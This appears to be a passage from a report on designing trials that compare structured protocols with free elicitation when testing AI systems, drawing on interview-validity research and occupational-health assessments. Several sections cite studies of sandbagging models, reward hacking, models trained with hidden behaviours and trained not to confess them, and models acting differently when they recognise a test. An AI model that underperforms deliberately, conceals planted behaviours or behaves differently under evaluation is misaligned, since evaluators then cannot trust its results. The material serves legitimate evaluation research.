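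Employers have the longest record of comparing structured with unstructured assessment. In a structured interview, every candidate gets much the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers by set rules, whereas in an unstructured one the interviewer decides what to ask and how to judge the answers. Research on interviews therefore covers differences in both elicitation and scoring, unlike most of the AI studies of rubrics. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) quote an earlier review describing the benefit of structure as one of the best-supported conclusions in 80 years of published research on interviewing.

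Researchers measure an interview's validity by the correlation between interview scores and later ratings of job performance. For many years the standard figures were 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones, from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), which combined 245 correlations covering 86,311 people. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lowered these estimates to 0.42 and 0.19.

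The reason is a statistical correction that researchers had applied too widely. An employer sees how people perform only if it hires them. If it hired them for their good interviews, their interview scores will all be fairly high, and that narrow range weakens the correlation between interview scores and job performance. Researchers compensate by scaling the correlation up, which is right for studies that follow applicants who were hired on the strength of the interview. But in about 80% of the studies on hiring methods, researchers tested or interviewed people who already had the job and whom the employer had usually chosen in some other way. Their scores vary almost as much as applicants' scores do, so the usual correction inflated the result.

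| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Older studies (McDaniel and colleagues), raw correlation | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Older studies, corrected for imprecise job ratings | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Older studies, with the old correction for range as well | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Newer studies, raw correlation | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Newer studies, with Sackett and colleagues' corrections | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Sackett and colleagues' combined estimate | 0.42 | 0.19 |

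After the revision, structured interviews ranked first among the selection methods that Sackett and colleagues compared, with about twice the validity of unstructured ones. But that ratio depends heavily on which studies one includes. Without the old correction, the older studies give validities of 0.37 for structured interviews and 0.27 for unstructured ones, a much smaller advantage. Most of the gap comes from the newer studies, which hardly overlap with the older ones. Both sets of studies compare employers that used structured interviews with other employers that did not, so some of the difference may come from differences in the firms and jobs.

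If interview scores and job performance follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.42 between them means that the higher scorer of two candidates will turn out to be the better worker about 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.19, the figure is 56%. The correlation also varies widely between settings. According to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, structured interviews can be expected to have a correlation below 0.18 in about one setting in ten, which is no better than the average unstructured interview.

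Interviewers agree more when they judge the same interview. *Employment Interview Reliability*, which combined 125 estimates covering 32,428 people, found an average agreement of 0.74 when interviewers sat on the same panel and 0.44 when they interviewed the candidate separately. Panel members hear the same answers, like evaluators who score one set of transcripts. Separate interviewers ask their own questions on different days, which is much closer to two complete evaluations of an AI system. By the standard formula, averaging the ratings of two separate interviewers would raise reliability only from 0.44 to about 0.61.

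The evidence on interviews should apply fairly well to comparing AI systems or predicting their typical performance. Interviews use few questions, which work partly because they are based on the job. Sackett and colleagues found that methods designed for a particular job generally predicted performance better than general measures of ability or personality. This suggests testing the invoice assistant with questions drawn from the accounts office's own work rather than with a public benchmark. The evidence is less relevant to finding the upper bounds of what a system can do, for which evaluators should adapt their prompts to each system.

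A provider can change an AI system overnight, whereas a job candidate will be much the same person next month. A company that tests ten invoice assistants and buys two will learn the accuracy in use of only those two. If it then tries to measure how well its protocol predicts that accuracy, it will face the same problem of narrow range as hiring researchers, who took decades to notice that they were correcting for it badly.

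### Functional capacity evaluations

The functional capacity evaluation used in occupational health is similar in purpose to finding an AI system's functional limits. An assessor takes an injured worker through a standard set of physical tasks, such as lifting, carrying and reaching, to judge what work the person can safely do. In a lifting test, the load typically increases in steps until the worker chooses to stop or the assessor sees signs that the next step would be unsafe.

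The battery fixes which tasks the worker performs, but its reliability has to be checked in two ways. Two assessors can watch the same lift and compare their judgements, which tests whether they agree. The worker can also repeat the lift a week later, which tests whether the result holds over time. A worker who lifts 20 kg on Monday might lift only 15 kg on Thursday after a bad night or because of fear of pain. In that case, even perfect agreement between the assessors on Monday would be weak evidence of what the worker can do in an ordinary week.

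An AI system doesn't get tired or heal, so an evaluator can repeat a task 20 times in an hour and measure the variation far more easily than a clinic could. The evaluator should still repeat the same tasks a month later, in case the provider has updated the system without announcing it. Just as an assessor has to consider whether a worker is holding back, an evaluator has to consider whether a poor prompt or, more rarely, deliberate underperformance has kept the score down.

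Raising the difficulty in steps works less well for testing AI systems. A worker who can lift 20 kg can normally lift 15 kg, so the assessor can stop at the first load that is too heavy. An AI system that succeeds at a harder task may still fail an easier one. The assistant might misread three-page invoices because the payment terms run over a page break, yet have no trouble with eight-page ones that open with a summary.

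A single step can also mislead by chance. Suppose A tests ten invoices at each of five lengths, from one page to 16, and treats fewer than eight right answers as a sign that the assistant has reached its limit. An assistant that is right 80% of the time at every length would still score below eight about a third of the time at each one. A should therefore test all five lengths, even after a failure, and report the score for each. The extra tests add little work, whereas an assessor who kept adding weight after a failed lift could injure the worker.

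## How can a structured protocol be compared fairly with free elicitation?

None of the studies of surgery, hiring or usability testing compared people who tested an AI system using a protocol with people who tested it without one. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), red-teaming exercises do not randomise human participants as subjects, so they can't show what caused a difference between testers. Those guidelines cover trials that randomise who gets to use an AI system. A trial of a protocol would instead give every participant the system and randomise who gets the protocol.

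Suppose a wholesalers' trade association is considering requiring anyone who tests invoice assistants for its members to use a protocol. It recruits 36 evaluators for a trial.

### Who tests what, and in what order

Every evaluator tests a practice assistant freely before anyone knows which arm they are in. The association groups people with similar results and randomly assigns half of each group to the structured arm and half to the free arm, with 18 people in each arm. Everyone then tests six assistants, spending half a day on each, with the same tools, access and computing budget.

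Evaluators learn as they go, so someone who catches one assistant mishandling credit notes will check the next one for the same fault. With 18 people per arm, the association can order the six assistants so that each one comes in each position for exactly three people per arm. Learning may still affect the two arms differently, because free evaluators may gradually build their own checklist. The association should therefore also report the results for each person's first assistant separately.

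A crossover design, in which every evaluator works in both arms, would need fewer people because each serves as their own comparison. *Is spreadsheet syntax better than numeric indexing for cell selection?* (2025), an experiment with students, shows the usual precautions. It randomly assigned the students to one of two orders, began with an unrecorded practice task, and used different data for the two sets of tasks.

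These precautions would not be enough here because of carryover, which *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (2024) describes as applying one treatment before the effect of the previous one has disappeared. Evaluators who had the list in the first session would remember it and use it in the "free" session too, which would shrink the measured benefit. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found that only about 3% modelled carryover in their statistical analysis. Separate arms are safer, and the practice assistant still gives a baseline for each person.

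"Equal time" also needs a definition. In the CheckList study, Ribeiro and colleagues included the time spent reading instructions and learning the tool in each tester's two hours. In their sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues started timing the evaluators when they received the models, and let them prepare beforehand. Including the learning time measures what a newcomer gains from the protocol in a day, while excluding it measures what a trained user gains. The association plans to require the protocol permanently, so it should train people before timing starts and give the free-elicitation group equally long general training in testing.

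### Structure or information?

Anyone who reads a protocol that mentions credit notes learns that they exist. If the structured arm finds more faults, that knowledge alone may be the cause, rather than the steps or the grid.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) faced this problem of fair comparison with automated evaluators in *Audit tools of the trade*. They used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and probes a target model, and judge models then rate the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. One test concerned reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target on a related benchmark raised the scores for all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. When the auditors were given only the benchmark's abstract, most of the increase remained. This follow-up was exploratory,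 with 20 runs per pairing, but without it the whole increase would have been attributed to the transcripts.

The association could add a third arm whose members receive every fact in the protocol as a plain briefing, without steps, a grid or a stopping rule. If they do as well as the structured arm, the briefing is enough. The third arm requires another 18 evaluators. If the association can run only two arms, it should compare the protocol with the briefing if it wants to learn whether the structure helps, or with ordinary practice if it wants to learn whether the protocol as a whole is worth adopting.

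### Planting the limits

To count omissions, the association needs systems whose limits it already knows. It can create these limits by altering the software around the model, for example by making the scanner drop the last line of each page, or by training the model on wrong answers. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used the second method in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They trained models to report whether a picture contains a square, but mislabelled every training picture of a chosen kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The models were about 99% accurate on other pictures and almost always wrong on the chosen kind.

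The association should check its planted limits just as carefully, with a few hundred cases inside and outside each one. Taylor and colleagues required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 points higher with its password than without it on at least one task, and allowed harmless models to lose no more than five points on any task in the game. They also ran a practice game to look for gaps in their information barriers.

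The way a fault is planted affects how easily evaluators find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, trained them not to confess, and had an AI agent investigate them. Averaged across the tools it was given, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that helped the agent on the easy group often hindered it on the hard one. The association should therefore plant limits in at least two ways and vary their difficulty.

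Researchers might plant 12 limits unevenly across the assistants, with four in one and none in another, and not tell the evaluators how many there are. The assistant with none could have a harmless oddity, such as excessive politeness, to tempt evaluators into reporting a limit that isn't there.

The trial is not a fair test if the person who writes the list knows the planted limits. The association should freeze the list before anyone chooses the limits, and the people who choose the limits should not see the list. They could draw the limits at random from faults that members' staff have reported in other products. Taylor and colleagues appointed a referee to enforce this kind of separation.

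Even then, the association should report results separately for the planted limits that the list happens to cover and those it doesn't. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some of their agents summaries of earlier conversations between Petri and the target. Those agents caught one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without the summaries. But they caught another, withholding information to protect animals, in only 37 runs, compared with 60. They questioned the target about a third as often and spent much of their effort on ideas from the summaries. Overall they did slightly worse, at 30.9% against 35.5%. If the researchers had planted only the first behaviour, the summaries would have seemed very helpful.

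### Fixing the outcomes

The association should write down its outcomes, and how it will calculate them, before the first session.

| Outcome | Measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | Share of the 12 planted limits that an evaluator did not report | Deciding whether a vague report counts |
| Evaluator variance | Spread of that share among the evaluators in one arm | The spread also depends on the average |
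| False limits | Share of reported limits that do not hold up on fresh cases | The assistants have real limits that nobody planted |
| Calibration | Brier score on 20 statements about each assistant, some true and some false | Statements shown before testing ends would act as a list |

The comparison should have one main outcome, omissions, because testing four independent outcomes at the 5% level gives about a 19% chance of at least one false positive.

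Plumb and colleagues match a report to a planted blind spot if a large enough share of the pictures it describes lies inside that blind spot. Several narrow reports can jointly cover a broad blind spot, so "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" together count as finding "zebras". Suppose the association has planted a fault that affects payment terms running over a page break, and A reports trouble with "three-page invoices". To apply the rule, someone who doesn't know which arm A is in would collect new three-page invoices and count how many have payment terms that cross a page break.

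False limits are harder to count. Plumb and colleagues note that calculating the share of false discoveries requires a complete list of the true ones, which they had because they generated every picture themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues had no such list, and their agents may have reported real, unplanted quirks of the original model. An invoice assistant will have such quirks too, so the association should retest every unmatched report.

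*EvalTree* (2025), a method for profiling a model's weaknesses, includes a similar check that measures the model's performance on test questions belonging to each reported weakness. The cases must be new, because if a system correctly processes 90% of some kind of invoice and an evaluator collects only the failures, the system will appear to fail on all of them.

### Did the evaluators follow the protocol?

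The association should measure adherence from the session logs, because experience with surgical teams shows that a ticked box doesn't reliably mean a step was done. The main analysis should keep all evaluators in the arm they were randomly assigned to, including those who skipped steps, because dropping them would undo the randomisation. If six of the 18 people in the structured arm skipped steps, the 12 who remain are probably the more careful ones, and the association would be comparing them with all 18 free evaluators, including the careless ones.

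A compliance check can reject a much larger share of runs in one condition than in another. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run about 5,000 statistical analyses and used another model to screen the transcripts for invalid work. The screening rejected 23% of runs under a neutral prompt and 57% under a prompt that encouraged agents to hunt for a favourable result.

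Results can also be missing from some conditions but not others. When Slater and colleagues tested whether targets would follow harmful instructions, the provider refused calls to one auditor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in two of the three conditions, so the researchers had to leave that auditor out of the analysis for that behaviour.

The free arm also needs monitoring, because an experienced evaluator without the protocol may bring a private checklist that is just as good. If the trial finds no difference, the association could use the logs to help tell whether the protocol was useless, evaluators ignored it, or they already knew its methods.

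### When the system notices the test

The two arms may also draw different behaviour from the same assistant. A grid tends to produce tidy, similar questions, which look more like a test than free exploration does. If the assistant recognises the test and behaves differently, evaluators might mistake this change for a strength or weakness of the protocol.

The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks were associated with safer behaviour across models and caused one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more often. Models also seem more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, which is reassuring for a trial about payment dates but not for one about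 leaked bank details. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that models tend to comply when they treat a prompt as a capability test, though this is a correlation.

The association can check for this by rewriting a sample of questions from each arm in the style of real staff messages and seeing whether the assistants' answers change. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends such rewrites, along with varied templates and null controls.

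Planting limits in a model may itself affect the test results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which training on documents about the design of evaluations made models score safer on safety benchmarks, although the models never mentioned being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours using documents that described fictional evaluations. Nobody has shown that this changed how those models behave under test, but a trial that plants limits with documents should probably use documents about something else.

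### How many evaluators?

In the CheckList study, six people per group were enough to show that the list raised the average number of notable bugs found for the model tested, but far too few to show how it affected the spread across people.

The spreads were 1.2 unaided, 1.7 with the list and 0.9 with templates. Ribeiro and colleagues don't say what these ± figures are, but they can't be standard errors. The six unaided testers covered 3.2 ± 0.7 capabilities, and a standard error of 0.7 would mean a standard deviation of about 1.7. Those testers covered only four kinds of capability between them, so with an average of 3.2 their standard deviation can't have been more than about 1.3. If the figures are 95% confidence intervals, the half-width for six people is almost the same as the standard deviation, so it is reasonable to read them as standard deviations.

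The usual test for a difference in spread, the F test, divides one group's variance by the other's:

(1.7 / 1.2)² ≈ 2.0 for the list, and (1.2 / 0.9)² ≈ 1.8 for the templates

The list group varied more than the unaided group, and the template group varied less. With six people in each group, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs a variance ratio above about 7.1, and neither difference is close to significant. The 95% interval for the list group's standard deviation runs from about half to nearly four times that of the unaided group, so the study is compatible with the list making evaluators either much more or much less alike.

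With n evaluators in each arm, a good approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a true variance ratio R is

n ≈ 2 + 4 × (2.8 / ln R)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. Halving the standard deviation makes R equal to 4, so n is about 18. A study with six people per arm would detect the same halving only about 27% of the time.

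| True reduction in the standard deviation | Evaluators needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| One half | 18 |
| One third | 50 |
| One quarter | 97 |

Expecting a protocol to halve the variance is optimistic. In the invented example with variance components, the checklist cut the variance of a single score only from 60 to 37.5, and detecting that would take about 145 evaluators per arm. If each evaluator's score is an average over six assistants, the run noise and the evaluator's leanings towards particular systems partly cancel out, and about 85 evaluators per arm are enough.

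Recruiting 170 people is possible in principle, since Weidinger and colleagues used 225 red teamers in one month. But their conversations averaged 16 turns, whereas the association wants three days from each person.

The F test also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and counts of found limits may not. The spread can also shrink simply because evaluators find more of the limits. If evaluators find each of 12 limits independently with a 50% chance, the number they find has a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the chance rises to 90%, the standard deviation falls to about 1.0, even though the evaluators work no more alike than before. The association should pilot the planted limits until evaluators using free elicitation find perhaps a third to a half of them, and report the average beside every measure of spread.

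### Letting models do the evaluating

Automated evaluators would make such a trial much cheaper. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations of their agent on 56 models, 16 times each, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. They note that researchers can't repeat a game with human auditors who have learned the answers. An agent can start each investigation with no memory of the last one, so the same agent can work in both arms without carryover. Sheshadri and colleagues also set aside 12 of the models to develop their tools. Protocol writers should likewise refine a protocol on systems that don't appear in the final trial.

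But 100 runs of one model are more like one evaluator working on 100 occasions than like 100 evaluators. The runs differ mostly because of random variation, and a protocol that reduces this variation may not reduce the differences between people at all. Bertran and colleagues created more variety by using four models and five personas, which ranged from sceptical to determined to find an effect. Between the two extremes, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. That gap depends on which personas the researchers chose to write, so it can't be used to estimate how much real evaluators differ.

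The same researchers also tried something close to a structured protocol. They gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied whether football referees show more red cards to darker-skinned players, and let them deviate where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's. This suggests a written method can narrow the spread of estimates, at least among models and for one analysis of a fixed dataset, though testing an AI system leaves evaluators many more choices.

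Models differ from human evaluators in ways that affect this comparison. Bertran and colleagues warn that AI analysts may take different paths from human ones and share blind spots from their training data. A model in the free arm may also have been trained on the published checklists, in which case it isn't working without them. Agents do skip steps, and those that Sheshadri and colleagues studied left one of their tools unused in two thirds of the runs that offered it. But they may not skip steps for the same reasons as a human evaluator, such as tiredness or a deadline.

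Even the protocol's wording may have to change for agents. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for agents typically open by assigning a role and a goal, while those for people open with an objective and often add rules about what not to do. If the association rewrites its protocol for agents, it will no longer be testing exactly the same protocol.

Automated evaluators are therefore most useful before the human trial. They can show which planted limits are too easy or too hard to find, where the matching rule has gaps, and which versions of the protocol are too weak to keep. The association could also run agents through both arms alongside the 36 people. If the protocol helps the agents about as much as it helps the people, later versions might need fewer human evaluators.
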